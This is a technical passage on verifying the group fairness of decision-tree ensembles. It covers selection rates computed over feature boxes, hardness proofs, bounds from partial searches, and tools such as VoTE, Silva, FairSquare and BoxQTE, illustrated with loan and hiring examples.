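If the features are independent only within each group, every $F_i$ becomes $F_{i\mid a}$, and the program stores one set of values per group. In the hiring example from Bastani and colleagues, the classifier rejects only applicants in the box with college rank above 5 and at most five years of experience. The probability of this box is $0.977 \times 0.159 = 0.155$ for women and $0.977 \times 0.023 = 0.022$ for men, so the selection rates are 84.5% and 97.8%. In the loan example, if applicants with race code 2 had incomes spread evenly from 0 to 600 instead of 0 to 1,000, the same trees would give them a selection rate of 0.50 instead of 0.70.

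Income and age usually rise together even within a group, so a realistic model has to allow for dependence. A Bayesian network draws each feature from a distribution that depends on a few others. For example, the distribution of income might depend on age and race. The probability of a box is then the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of values inside it, which standard algorithms compute by eliminating one feature at a time. According to *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), the computation required grows exponentially with the network's tree-width, a measure of how far its graph is from being a tree. If the graph is a tree and each of the $d$ features has $k$ possible values, a box takes roughly $dk^2$ steps. In a densely connected network, even a single box can require too much computation.

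Probabilistic circuits avoid this problem by design. A circuit builds a joint distribution out of one-feature distributions with two operations: weighted sums, which mix alternative distributions, and products, which combine separate sets of features. To find the probability of a box, a program replaces each one-feature distribution by the probability of the box's interval and evaluates the circuit once, from the bottom up. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) gives the time for such queries as linear in the size of the circuit. A simple case is a mixture of $K$ populations, each with independent features:

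$$\Pr[x \in B] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{i=1}^{d} \big(F_{ik}(r_i) - F_{ik}(l_i)\big).$$

This takes $K$ times as much computation as full independence. Features can still be correlated overall, for example if one component describes young people with low incomes and another describes older people with high ones.

In their income experiment, Morettin and colleagues modeled the population with a density estimation tree, which is a decision tree whose leaves store probabilities instead of decisions. If the probability is spread evenly within each leaf, we can find a box's probability by multiplying each leaf's probability by the fraction of the leaf that lies in the box, then adding the results.

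Correlated Gaussians are probably the most familiar model of dependent features, but the integral of a correlated normal density over a box has no closed form in general, so a program has to approximate it numerically. Spallitta, Masina and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness*, present a solver that integrates piecewise polynomials exactly and Gaussian densities approximately. If the approximation uses random sampling, the selection rate again has a statistical error, and avoiding that error is much of the reason for using boxes.

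Under a normal distribution, the features that a box doesn't restrict drop out without any calculation, so a leaf at depth three needs an integral of at most three dimensions. A box from an ensemble of 50 trees may restrict every feature. The calculation can be kept exact by approximating the density with piecewise polynomials, which Morettin and colleagues note can come as close as desired. It can also be kept exact by using a mixture of uncorrelated Gaussians, which is a small probabilistic circuit and needs only one-dimensional functions.

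### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity compares selection rates among qualified people only. Let $q_a(B)$ be the probability that a member of group $a$ whose features lie in box $B$ is qualified. Then

$$\Pr[f(x)=1 \mid A=a,\ Q=1] = \frac{\sum_{B\,:\,f(B)=1} \Pr[x\in B \mid A=a]\; q_a(B)}{\sum_{B} \Pr[x\in B \mid A=a]\; q_a(B)}.$$

The denominator is a sum over all boxes, including those the model rejects. The trees contain no information about $q_a(B)$, so the calculation needs a second model that relates the true label to the features and the group. Albarghouthi and colleagues make qualification part of each applicant's record, so the population model generates it along with the rest of the record. If the label model is a tree with a probability at each leaf, cutting the boxes along its thresholds as well makes $q_a$ constant on each piece within a group.

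For the loan ensemble, suppose that 50% of applicants with incomes below 300 would repay, 80% of those with incomes from 300 to below 600, and 90% of those with incomes of 600 or above, regardless of race and age. Overall, 75% of each group would repay. The box that refuses older applicants with race code 2 and incomes below 600 must now be split at an income of 300, because the repayment rate changes there. Among people who would repay, the selection rate is 0.90 for codes 0–1 and 0.74 for code 2. Both rates are higher than before because the model mostly refuses people who are less likely to repay. The ratio of the two rates is still 0.82.

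### Why exact rates are hard to compute for ensembles

Morettin and colleagues attribute the computation needed for exact verification to the number of regions and the integral over each one. With independent features, the integral over a box takes very little computation, so almost all the difficulty comes from the number of boxes. The following construction makes it very unlikely that any fast method exists for computing the selection rate, even one that avoids going through the boxes, and even if every feature is an independent fair coin.

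A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause names three alternatives, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and is true if at least one of them is. Counting the solutions of such formulas is a standard #P-complete problem. Given a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, build a tree ensemble as follows:

1. Create one yes-or-no feature for each variable, with probability ½ of being 1.
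2. For each clause, build a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. It outputs 0 as soon as one of them makes the clause true, and −1 if none does. Such a tree has three tests and four leaves.
3. Add a tree with a single leaf worth ½.

The ensemble's output for an input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - (\text{number of clauses that } x \text{ violates}).$$

The ensemble's score is positive if $x$ violates no clause and negative otherwise, so the ensemble approves exactly the solutions of the formula. Since all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely, the selection rate is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. Computing the exact rate is therefore #P-hard, because multiplying it by $2^n$ gives the number of solutions.

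For example, if the clauses are "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", only the inputs 000 and 110 violate a clause. The ensemble therefore approves six of the eight inputs, and its selection rate is 0.75.

The same idea works for a random forest, which averages its trees' outputs and compares the result with ½. Each clause tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and 0 if not, and $m-1$ additional trees always output 0. The average is $m/(2m-1)$, just above ½, if all $m$ clauses are true, and below ½ otherwise.

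Several published results are close to this one. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that counting the inputs on which a forest's trees tie is #P-complete, even with yes-or-no features and at most four leaves per tree. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study what they call counting completions, the problem of fixing some features of an input and finding the share of settings of the remaining features that leave the prediction unchanged. If the only fixed feature is the protected attribute and the prediction is an approval, this share is the group's selection rate under fair-coin features. They show that the problem takes polynomial time for a single tree but is #P-complete for ensembles even if the size of each tree is bounded by a constant,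 so keeping the trees shallow does not remove the difficulty.

Requiring that a higher value of a feature never hurts an applicant doesn't make the problem easier either. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that counting satisfying assignments remains #P-hard when every clause has two variables and no "not". The construction then uses trees with three leaves, and switching a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a refusal.

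All of these results concern the worst case. A trained ensemble is not built to encode a logic puzzle, and if it has few enough boxes to list, we can compute its selection rates exactly.

### Differences are easier to approximate than ratios

Adding one tree extends the proof to comparisons between groups. Let $A$ be a binary protected attribute, and let the new tree output $m$ for group $b$ and 0 for group $a$. Every member of group $b$ then has a positive sum, so $p_b = 1$, while $p_a$ is still the share of inputs that satisfy the formula. The parity difference $p_b - p_a$ is one minus that share, and the parity ratio $p_a/p_b$ equals that share, so computing either one exactly is #P-hard.

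Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always approximate the ratio to within a factor of $K$, even if $K$ is a billion. Such a program would have to return 0 for a formula without solutions, because the true ratio is 0, and a positive number for a formula with at least one. It would therefore decide whether a formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

The difference has no such obstacle if an additive error is acceptable. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples,

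$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random members of a group are enough to estimate its selection rate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.01 and a 99.9% chance of success, this is about 38,000 applicants per group, however many trees and features there are. The difference between two such estimates is then off by at most 0.02, with probability at least 99.8%.

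The two measures behave differently when selection rates are tiny. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, group $a$ has a selection rate of about $10^{-30}$. Replacing this rate with zero barely changes the difference but completely changes the ratio in relative terms. Lenders usually approve an appreciable share of applicants, so good estimates of the rates also give a good estimate of the ratio. With rates of 0.85 and 0.70, each known to within 0.01, the ratio is between 0.80 and 0.85. For a job that goes to 1% of applicants, the same error would leave the ratio almost undetermined.

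### Few trees, few features and mean scores

The construction needs one tree per clause and one feature per variable, so it doesn't apply to ensembles with a small, fixed number of either. Bassan and colleagues give a running time of $O(m^k)$ for counting completions in an ensemble of $k$ trees with at most $m$ leaves each. They also show that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no algorithm can confine the effect of $k$ to a factor that doesn't depend on tree size. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones. Three trees with 128 leaves each have about two million leaf combinations, while fifty trees with eight leaves each have about $10^{45}$, although the total number of leaves is nearly the same. Someone who needs exact selection rates could therefore choose to train a few deep trees, though this might reduce accuracy. The running time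 is also polynomial when the number of features is small and fixed, because the grid limits the number of boxes.

One group statistic is easy to compute for an ensemble of any size: the mean raw score, which is the average of the sum before the model compares it with the threshold. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each tree can be handled separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j T_j(x) \,\Big|\, A=a\Big] = \sum_j \sum_{\ell \in \text{leaves}(T_j)} v_\ell \, \Pr[x \in \ell \mid A=a],$$

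where $v_\ell$ is the value of leaf $\ell$. The calculation needs one probability per leaf and no intersections at all. An ensemble of fifty trees with eight leaves each takes 400 leaf probabilities per group.

Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, derive this formula for another purpose. When some of a person's features are missing, their method averages the prediction over all possible values of those features, weighted by a probabilistic circuit fitted to the data. Treating every feature except the protected attribute as missing gives the group's mean score. In a test predicting insurance costs with a forest of five trees, the method had a lower error than filling in medians or using XGBoost's default branches when values were missing only at prediction time.

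Mean scores can rank groups in a different order from selection rates, because only the sign of each applicant's score affects the decision. In the loan ensemble, with income and age uniform as before, the mean scores are 0.986 for race codes 0–1, 0.422 for code 2 and 0.974 for codes 3–4. Applicants with codes 0–1 have the highest mean score, yet the model refuses 15% of them and nobody with code 3 or 4. In the mean for codes 0–1, some applicants' high scores offset others' negative scores.

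The shortcut does not work for thresholded decisions because they depend on which leaves occur together. Suppose two trees each output +1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half, and an applicant is selected if the sum is positive. If both trees use the same test, half of the applicants are selected. If the tests are independent, a quarter are selected, and if the trees always disagree, none are. The selection rates differ even though each leaf has probability ½ and the mean score is zero in all three cases. The hardness construction is an extreme example. A random input violates each clause of three different variables with probability ⅛, so the mean score is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{8}$ for every formula with $m$ such clauses, whether it has millions of solutions or none.

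The shortcut also fails for the mean predicted probability of a boosted model, because the sigmoid function is not linear. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the mean output of a logistic regression is #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. With yes-or-no features, a logistic regression is equivalent to a boosted ensemble in which every tree has a single test, so the result applies to the simplest boosted trees. A forest that averages its leaf values has no sigmoid, so its mean output is still easy to compute.

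Research on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features, has found the same split. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two common variants can be computed in polynomial time for tree ensembles that output a number, even if the features follow a hidden Markov model, which allows dependence between them. For ensembles that output a class, one of these variants is #P-hard even when the features are independent. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends the polynomial-time result to tensor trains, a broader family of distributions that represents probabilities as products of small arrays.

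## Lower and upper bounds from an unfinished search

Listing every box of a large ensemble can take too long to be practical, and the hardness results make a fast general method unlikely. But a search stopped at any point still gives lower and upper bounds on each group's selection rate.

For each group $a$, let $L_a$ be the total probability of the approved boxes found so far, and let $U_a$ be one minus the total probability of the refused boxes found so far. Then

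$$L_a \le p_a \le U_a,$$

and the gap $U_a - L_a$ is the share of the group that the search has not yet settled. $L_a$ starts at 0 and $U_a$ at 1, and they meet when no boxes are left. BoxQTE keeps bounds of the same kind for the flip rate.

### From selection rates to a difference and a ratio

The difference between groups $a$ and $b$ is greatest if the ensemble approves every unsettled member of $a$ and refuses every unsettled member of $b$. It is smallest in the opposite case. The same reasoning applies to the ratio:

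$$L_a - U_b \;\le\; p_a - p_b \;\le\; U_a - L_b, \qquad\qquad \frac{L_a}{U_b} \;\le\; \frac{p_a}{p_b} \;\le\; \frac{U_a}{L_b}.$$

The width of the interval for the difference is the sum of the two groups' gaps. Once a search has settled 95% of each group, the width is 0.10 for any model and any selection rates.

The ratio has no such guarantee. Its upper bound divides by $L_b$, the approvals found so far in group $b$, so it is infinite until the search finds the first approved box for that group and is too loose to be useful while $L_b$ is close to zero. With $U_a = 0.9$ and $L_b = 0.01$, the upper bound is 90. The lower bound divides by $U_b$, which is never above 1, so the lower bound is at least $L_a$.

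If a lender approves most applicants, $L_b$ soon becomes large enough for the upper bound to be informative. Getting an informative bound is harder for a job that goes to about 1% of applicants. Suppose a search has settled 99% of each group and found 0.5% of each group approved. The difference between the approval rates is then at most 0.01 in either direction, but their ratio could be anywhere from one third to 3. To confine the ratio to within about 10% of 1, the search would have to reduce the unsettled share to a tenth of the approved share it has found, which means settling about 99.9% of each group.

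An auditor who only wants to know whether the ratio reaches a required value $t$ can often stop much sooner, once the lower bound reaches $t$ or the upper bound falls below it. If a share $m$ of each group is still unsettled, then $L_a$ is at least $p_a - m$ and $U_b$ is at most $p_b + m$, and the corresponding limits hold for $U_a$ and $L_b$. One of the two must therefore have happened by the time that

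$$m < \frac{|p_a - t\,p_b|}{1+t}.$$

In the loan ensemble, race code 2 has a selection rate of 0.70. With $t = 0.8$, comparing it with codes 3–4, whose rate is 1.00, requires settling at most about 94.4% of each group. Comparing it with codes 0–1, whose rate is 0.85, may require settling 98.9%, because the ratio of 0.82 is closer to $t$. If the ratio is exactly $t$, the search may have to run to the end.

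These bounds can be wider than necessary because they treat the two groups as unrelated. If the trees don't use the protected attribute and all other features are independent of it, the groups have equal selection rates and no search is needed. But a program that relies only on $L$ and $U$, and has settled 90% of each group, would still allow a difference of 0.10 either way.

### Settling a large box with one check

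Ensemble boxes are often much smaller than necessary, since neighbouring boxes may have the same decision. A search can settle a whole region at once if it can show that every input in the region gets the same decision.

Take any box $B$, however large. In each tree, find the leaves that inputs in $B$ can reach, written $\text{reach}_j(B)$ for tree $j$, and note the smallest and largest of their values. Adding these up over the trees gives

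$$s_{\min}(B) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{\ell \in \text{reach}_j(B)} v_\ell, \qquad s_{\max}(B) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{\ell \in \text{reach}_j(B)} v_\ell .$$

Every input in $B$ has a sum between these two numbers. If $s_{\min}(B)$ is positive, a boosted ensemble approves every input in the box. If $s_{\max}(B)$ is zero or negative, it refuses every input in the box. Otherwise the check is inconclusive. For a random forest, one divides both sums by the number of trees and compares the results with ½.

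Two tools use this check to test robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input can alter its classification. The first is an extension of VoTE, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*. The extension splits a box along the leaves of the first tree and bounds the combined output of the other trees. A checker then labels each piece "pass", "fail" or "unsure", and VoTE splits only the unsure pieces along the leaves of the next tree.

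Ranzato and Zanella (2020) present the second tool, Silva, in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Abstract interpretation, a standard technique for analysing software, follows sets of possible values through a program instead of single values. Silva also splits only inconclusive boxes, one tree at a time. Ranzato and Zanella prove that its final answer is exact if boxes can represent every test in the trees without loss, as they can when each test uses a single feature.

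Neither paper computes selection rates. The following adaptation is a derivation from their method:

1. Start with the whole input space as the only open box, and set $L_a = 0$ and $U_a = 1$ for every group.
2. Take the open box with the most probability and compute $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$.
3. If the ensemble approves the entire box, add $\Pr[x \in B \mid A = a]$ to each $L_a$. If it refuses the entire box, subtract this probability from each $U_a$.
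4. If the check is inconclusive, cut the box at a threshold inside it and return both pieces to the open boxes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the bounds answer the question or no open boxes remain.

The search must end because the trees contain a finite number of thresholds. Once no threshold divides a box, only one leaf per tree is reachable, so $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are equal and the decision is certain. A box that contains members of several groups does not have to be split by group, because it adds a separate probability to each group's total.

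The check takes little computation. For fifty trees with eight leaves each, it looks at no more than 400 leaves. However, it adds up the trees' extreme outputs, which may never occur together. Suppose each of fifty trees outputs 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently of the others. About 95% of applicants then have sums between −1.4 and 1.4, but the interval for the whole input space runs from −5 to 5. The check is therefore often inconclusive for large boxes, even if nearly everyone in them gets the same decision.

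On the hardness construction with clause trees, this search counts the solutions of a formula by backtracking. Cutting a box fixes one variable. The check rejects a box as soon as the fixed variables violate a clause, and accepts it once they satisfy every clause. Existing programs that count solutions by backtracking use the same two rules, and some formulas are still too hard for them.

### Six boxes for the loan ensemble

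For the loan ensemble as a whole, the first tree's output ranges from −0.17 to 0.85, the second's from −0.19 to 1.75 and the third's from −1.30 to 0.72. The sum is therefore between −1.66 and 3.32, a range too wide to determine the ensemble's decision.

Cutting at age 50 is much more informative. Below 50, the smallest outputs again add up to 0.36, so one check is enough to establish that half of every group is approved. The lowest sum that anyone under 50 gets is 0.51. The sum of 0.36 is lower because no one can get both smallest outputs. The first tree outputs −0.17 only for incomes below 300, and the second outputs −0.19 only for incomes of at least 600.

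From age 50 upwards, the sum ranges from −0.77 to 1.30. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the search has to divide the box again. For incomes of at least 600, the minimum is $-0.02 + 1.75 - 1.30 = 0.43$, so the ensemble approves the whole box. If income and age are uniform and independent of race, as before, these two boxes contain 70% of every group. Every selection rate is then at least 0.70, so the parity difference between any two groups is at most 0.30 in either direction, and the ratio is between 0.70 and 1.43.

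Only applicants aged 50 or over with incomes below 600 remain. Four more boxes settle them, and the bounds tighten as follows.

| Box settled | Decision | Race 0–1 | Race 2 | Race 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 50 | approve | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Age at least 50, income at least 600 | approve | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Age at least 50, income below 600, race 3–4 | approve | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
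| Age at least 50, income below 600, race 2 | refuse | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Age at least 50, income below 300, race 0–1 | refuse | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Age at least 50, income 300 to below 600, race 0–1 | approve | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The search needs six boxes to find the exact selection rates, while the full list has twelve. It computes eleven intervals, including those for inconclusive checks. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule could stop after the fourth box, when the rate is known to be exactly 0.70 for code 2 and 1.00 for codes 3–4. The ratio of these rates is below 0.80, so the rule is violated even though the rate for codes 0–1 could still be anything from 0.70 to 1.00.

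With pruning, unlike in a full listing, the order in which the search takes the trees changes the final number of boxes. Splitting along whole trees, as VoTE and Silva do, gives the same six boxes if the search takes the third tree first, then the second and then the first, but ten boxes if it follows the order of the trees in the model. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani leave finding the best order for future work.

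For a fairness test, the search could also choose boxes according to what has to be proved. Showing that group $a$'s rate is too low compared with group $b$'s requires finding refusals in $a$ and approvals in $b$, so a box whose interval lies mostly on one side of zero is a promising candidate. This is also a derivation, and whether it saves time on a real ensemble would need to be tested.

### How much pruning saves

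The measurements for VoTE and Silva come from robustness checks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked whether changing each input by up to 5% could alter a forest's predictions for 3,000 test cases. The forest had 25 trees of depth 15 and predicted vehicle collisions. The original VoTE took 1,637 seconds and the extended version took 2. They also tested a forest of 50 trees of depth 5 that recognises handwritten digits, with changes confined to a window of 5 by 5 pixels. The time fell from nearly six hours to 91 seconds. The speedup on the digits was much smaller for boosted ensembles. The largest, with 75 trees of depth 10, took 183 seconds instead of 689.

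A robustness check starts from a small box around one input, where many trees have only one reachable leaf, and it can stop as soon as it finds an input with a different classification. Bounding a selection rate requires searching the whole input space, where every leaf is reachable at first. We can therefore infer little from these speed-ups about how long it would take to bound a selection rate.

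The distribution of running time is a better guide. In one of the slower digit experiments, a single image took 34% of the running time. Ranzato and Zanella found a similar pattern with a boosted ensemble of 25 trees of depth 7, trained on measurements from electric motors. Silva finished 99.79% of the 10,000 test samples in under 30 seconds each, but the slowest took nearly 23 minutes. If the difficult regions of a fairness search also contain little probability, stopping early would leave only a small gap between the bounds.

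Silva already reports its results as bounds when it runs out of time. Ranzato and Zanella gave it one second per image and report that a forest of 50 trees of depth 25 classified 43.1% of the digit images stably, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The margin comes from images that Silva had not finished, which could be stable or unstable. These bounds are calculated in the same way as $L_a$ and $U_a$, with each test image carrying a weight of one in 10,000. Because the margin reflects unfinished images and not statistical error, the stable share of those 10,000 images is guaranteed to lie within it.

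### FairSquare's search for boxes

The use of boxes to compute guaranteed bounds on group fairness predates these tools. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) proposed using an SMT solver to find boxes on which a program makes one decision, and adding up their probabilities. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), named after the tool, gives the full algorithm.

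The running example is the hiring program mentioned earlier. The population model draws a number for ethnicity from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and anyone above 10 belongs to the minority. College rank has mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and the model adds 5 to the rank for members of the minority. Years of experience have mean 10 and standard deviation 5 for everyone. The program does not use ethnicity, and it hires applicants whose college ranks fifth or better or whose years of experience minus college rank exceed −5.

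FairSquare first turns the population model and the hiring program into a single logical formula $\varphi$. Quantifier elimination removes the intermediate variables, such as the adjusted college rank, which leaves only the three random draws. The formula is true if the draws produce, say, a minority applicant whom the program hires. The draws that satisfy $\varphi$ form a region in three dimensions, and the probability of the event is the region's volume weighted by the density of the draws.

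To find a box inside the region, the tool introduces a lower end $l_i$ and an upper end $u_i$ for each random draw $x_i$ and requires

$$\bigwedge_i (l_i < u_i) \;\wedge\; \forall x \Big( \bigwedge_i (l_i \le x_i \le u_i) \Rightarrow \varphi(x) \Big).$$

The second part requires every point of the box to satisfy $\varphi$. For the region $x \ge y \ge 0$, for example, this requirement reduces to $l_y \ge 0$ and $l_x \ge u_y$. One solution is the box with $x$ from 5 to 7 and $y$ from 0 to 5. Whenever the solver returns such a box, FairSquare computes its probability from the cumulative distribution functions and adds it to the lower bound.

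The next box must not overlap the earlier ones, or the tool would count some applicants twice. For each used box with ends $l'_i$ and $u'_i$, FairSquare therefore adds the constraint

$$\bigvee_i \big( u_i < l'_i \;\vee\; l_i > u'_i \big),$$

which places the new box entirely to one side of the old one in at least one dimension. The upper bound comes from running the same search on the negation of $\varphi$ and subtracting the result from 1. An earlier version of the paper, by Albarghouthi and colleagues, explains that each round looks for eight boxes. The ratio, rewritten with joint probabilities, contains four of them, and each needs one box for its event and one for the negation.

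Without guidance, the solver could keep returning tiny boxes that contain almost no probability. It would be best to get the box with the most probability each time, but solvers can't maximise such an expression. FairSquare therefore approximates each density by a step function with a few steps, because the area under a step function can be written in linear arithmetic. It then searches for a box that covers at least a given share of the approximate probability in every dimension. When no such box is left, it lowers the required share and tries again. It also stretches each box as far as possible, one dimension at a time. FairSquare uses the approximation only to guide the search and computes the probability of each box from the true distribution, so a crude approximation can slow it down but can't make its bounds wrong.

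Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the lower bound never falls and converges to the exact probability over the region where the step functions are positive. Covering an unbounded space takes a series of searches on separate regions. FairSquare therefore eventually proves or disproves any requirement unless the ratio is exactly at the threshold, in which case it may run forever. The hiring program needs infinitely many boxes for an exact answer because its rule compares experience with college rank. This makes the rule's boundary slanted, and boxes can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase shape. Trees that test one feature at a time avoid this problem, unless the population model compares features.

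The two selection rates in this example are easy to compute directly. The program hires about 9.0% of the minority and 18.6% of the majority, a ratio of about 0.48. The version that gives experience five times the weight has a ratio of about 0.95. FairSquare only had to show whether each ratio was above or below the required 0.9, and quite loose bounds would be enough for the first because it is so far below.

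The boxes can also serve as a certificate. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that an outsider can recompute the probabilities and confirm that each box lies inside the right region, without trusting the program that found the boxes. For a tree ensemble, this would mean checking that the boxes don't overlap, recomputing $s_{\min}$ or $s_{\max}$ for each, and adding up the probabilities. The certificate for the loan ensemble has six lines. It holds only for the stated population model, which Albarghouthi and colleagues imagine a government agency might publish, for example based on census data.

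### What FairSquare proved

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on models that predict from census data whether a person has a high income. They required the rate of high-income predictions for women to be more than 0.85 times the rate for men. They trained four decision trees, four support vector machines (which here compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold) and three small neural networks, and added a modified version of one tree and of one support vector machine. Pairing each of these 13 models with each of three population models gave 39 problems.

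In the first population model, all features are independent. The second is a Bayesian network in which other features depend on sex. The third adds the condition that a person's age can't be lower than their years of education. This condition creates a slanted boundary because it compares two features.

With a 900-second search limit, FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems, proving 21 models fair and 11 unfair. It solved every problem that involved a tree. The number in each tree's name below is how many conditionals the tree has, and the times are for the search alone.

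| Tree | Independent features | Bayesian network | Network with age condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT4 | fair, 1.3 s | unfair, 2.2 s | unfair, 6.6 s |
| DT14 | fair, 4.2 s | fair, 52.3 s | fair, 130.9 s |
| DT16 | fair, 7.7 s | unfair, 15.3 s | unfair, 38.2 s |
| DT16, modified | fair, 5.1 s | fair, 32.0 s | fair, 91.0 s |
| DT44 | fair, 63.5 s | unfair, 178.9 s | unfair, 484.0 s |

None of the four original trees uses sex as a feature, but three are unfair when the population model links sex to other features. The exception, DT14, is also the least accurate. It predicts 71% of its training data correctly, compared with 79% to 82% for the others. The modified version of DT16 randomly overturns 15% of the low-income predictions for women. This makes it fair under all three population models, but reduces its accuracy from 79% to 76% and makes its predictions depend on sex.

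The paper gives two different results for DT44 with the Bayesian network. According to the text, FairSquare ran out of time with the ratio between 0.70 and 0.88, but the table of results lists the tree as unfair after 178.9 seconds. Both the published version and the earlier one contain this discrepancy. The totals of 32 solved, 21 fair and 11 unfair agree only with the table, so the text probably describes an older run. An interval of 0.70 to 0.88 could not settle a requirement of 0.85, but it would have disproved one of 0.9 and proved one of 0.65.

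The ratio's upper bound can still be very large when a problem is left unsolved. After 634 solver calls, the ratio for the largest support vector machine with independent features was still between 0.02 and 35.3. For the largest neural network, it was between 0.03 and 674.7. Both models weigh several features against each other, so their decision boundaries are slanted and take many small boxes to approximate.

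Most of the problems required both ways of finding larger boxes. On DT16 with independent features, FairSquare never brought the ratio's bounds into the range from 0.01 to 4 when it ran without stretching and used either a single flat step per density or no density guidance. With five steps per density, it found useful bounds even without stretching.

The experiments included no tree ensembles, and FairSquare may not cope with large ones. Its quantifier elimination did not finish within two hours on three programs with thousands of paths, taken from the tests of an earlier tool. The earlier tool computed bounds for each program in that time by examining only the most important paths. An ensemble of fifty trees can have far more combinations of paths than these programs have paths. Using score intervals avoids the problem because each tree is handled separately, without building one formula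 for the whole ensemble.

### Computing the ratio itself

FairSquare stops as soon as it has compared the ratio with the threshold, so its final bounds may be wide. Weighted model integration aims for the number itself. The task is to integrate a weight function, such as a probability density, over all solutions of a formula that mixes true-or-false variables with linear inequalities:

$$\sum_{\mu} \int_{\varphi_\mu(x)} w_\mu(x)\, dx .$$

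Here $\mu$ runs over the possible settings of the true-or-false variables, and $\varphi_\mu$ and $w_\mu$ are the formula and the weight that remain once those variables are fixed. Computing a parity ratio requires a few such integrals, for example the probability that an applicant belongs to the minority and gets the job.

The solver by Spallitta and colleagues divides the solutions into convex regions with flat sides, which need not be boxes, so a slanted boundary is one side of a region and doesn't require a staircase of boxes. Much of the solver's speed comes from following the structure of the weight function. If nested conditions define a density, it avoids listing combinations of conditions that don't affect the weight.

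Spallitta and colleagues applied the solver to both versions of FairSquare's hiring program. Because the population model uses normal distributions, they estimated the integrals by random sampling and repeated the calculation five times. The original program again failed the requirement of 0.9, and the version with more weight on experience passed it. The solver finds the regions exactly, so sampling errors affect only their probabilities. But the sampling library gives no statistical guarantee on the relative error, so the result is an estimate of the ratio, whereas FairSquare's interval is looser but proven. Spallitta and colleagues leave a statistical guarantee and tests on more realistic programs for future work.

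This trade-off is often avoidable for tree ensembles, because the probability of each box can be computed without sampling if the features are independent within each group. A program can then work towards the exact ratio and have guaranteed bounds whenever it stops.

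## How often changing a protected attribute changes the decision

An applicant counts towards the flip rate only if changing their protected attribute would move them to a box with the opposite decision, so the flip rate depends on pairs of boxes, unlike a selection rate. BoxQTE, the tool for which Zhao and colleagues devised the toy loan ensemble, finds these pairs and computes guaranteed bounds on the share of the input space they affect.

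### Yes-or-no verifiers for trees

Earlier fairness verifiers for trees gave yes-or-no results. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) applied the robustness tool Silva to one person at a time. Silva checks whether the ensemble gives the same decision throughout a region that contains everyone similar to that person. Repeating the check over a test set gives the share of records that pass, but provides no guarantee for people who aren't similar to anyone in the set.

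*Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) verifies whole regions of the input space, such as all customers with a monthly salary above $4,000. One of its two methods takes the list of boxes from VoTE and flags any two that have different decisions, overlap on every unprotected feature and have different intervals for a protected one. If a region touches no flagged box, changing a protected attribute never changes the decision for an input in that region. Flagging whole boxes overstates the problem because the protected attribute may matter in only part of each box, and BoxQTE measures that part.

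### Tolerance and confidence

BoxQTE's measure has two parameters that the plain flip rate lacks. The tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ lets the comparison applicant differ slightly in unprotected feature $i$, and the confidence threshold $\kappa$ excludes applicants about whom the model is unsure. The confidence in a decision is

$$c(x) = \max\big(\sigma(s(x)),\ 1-\sigma(s(x))\big),$$

where $s(x)$ is the sum of the trees' outputs. Let $X_\kappa$ be the set of inputs with $c(x) > \kappa$. An input $x$ in $X_\kappa$ is a counterexample if some input $x'$ gets the opposite decision, differs from $x$ in at least one protected attribute, and satisfies $|x_i - x'_i| \le \varepsilon_i$ for every unprotected feature. With $X_{\text{unfair}}$ for the set of counterexamples and $|\cdot|$ for volume, the measure is

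$$M = 1 - \frac{|X_{\text{unfair}}|}{|X_\kappa|}.$$

The confidence requirement applies to $x$ but not to $x'$. When $\kappa = 0.5$ and every $\varepsilon_i = 0$, $M$ is one minus the flip rate under uniform inputs.

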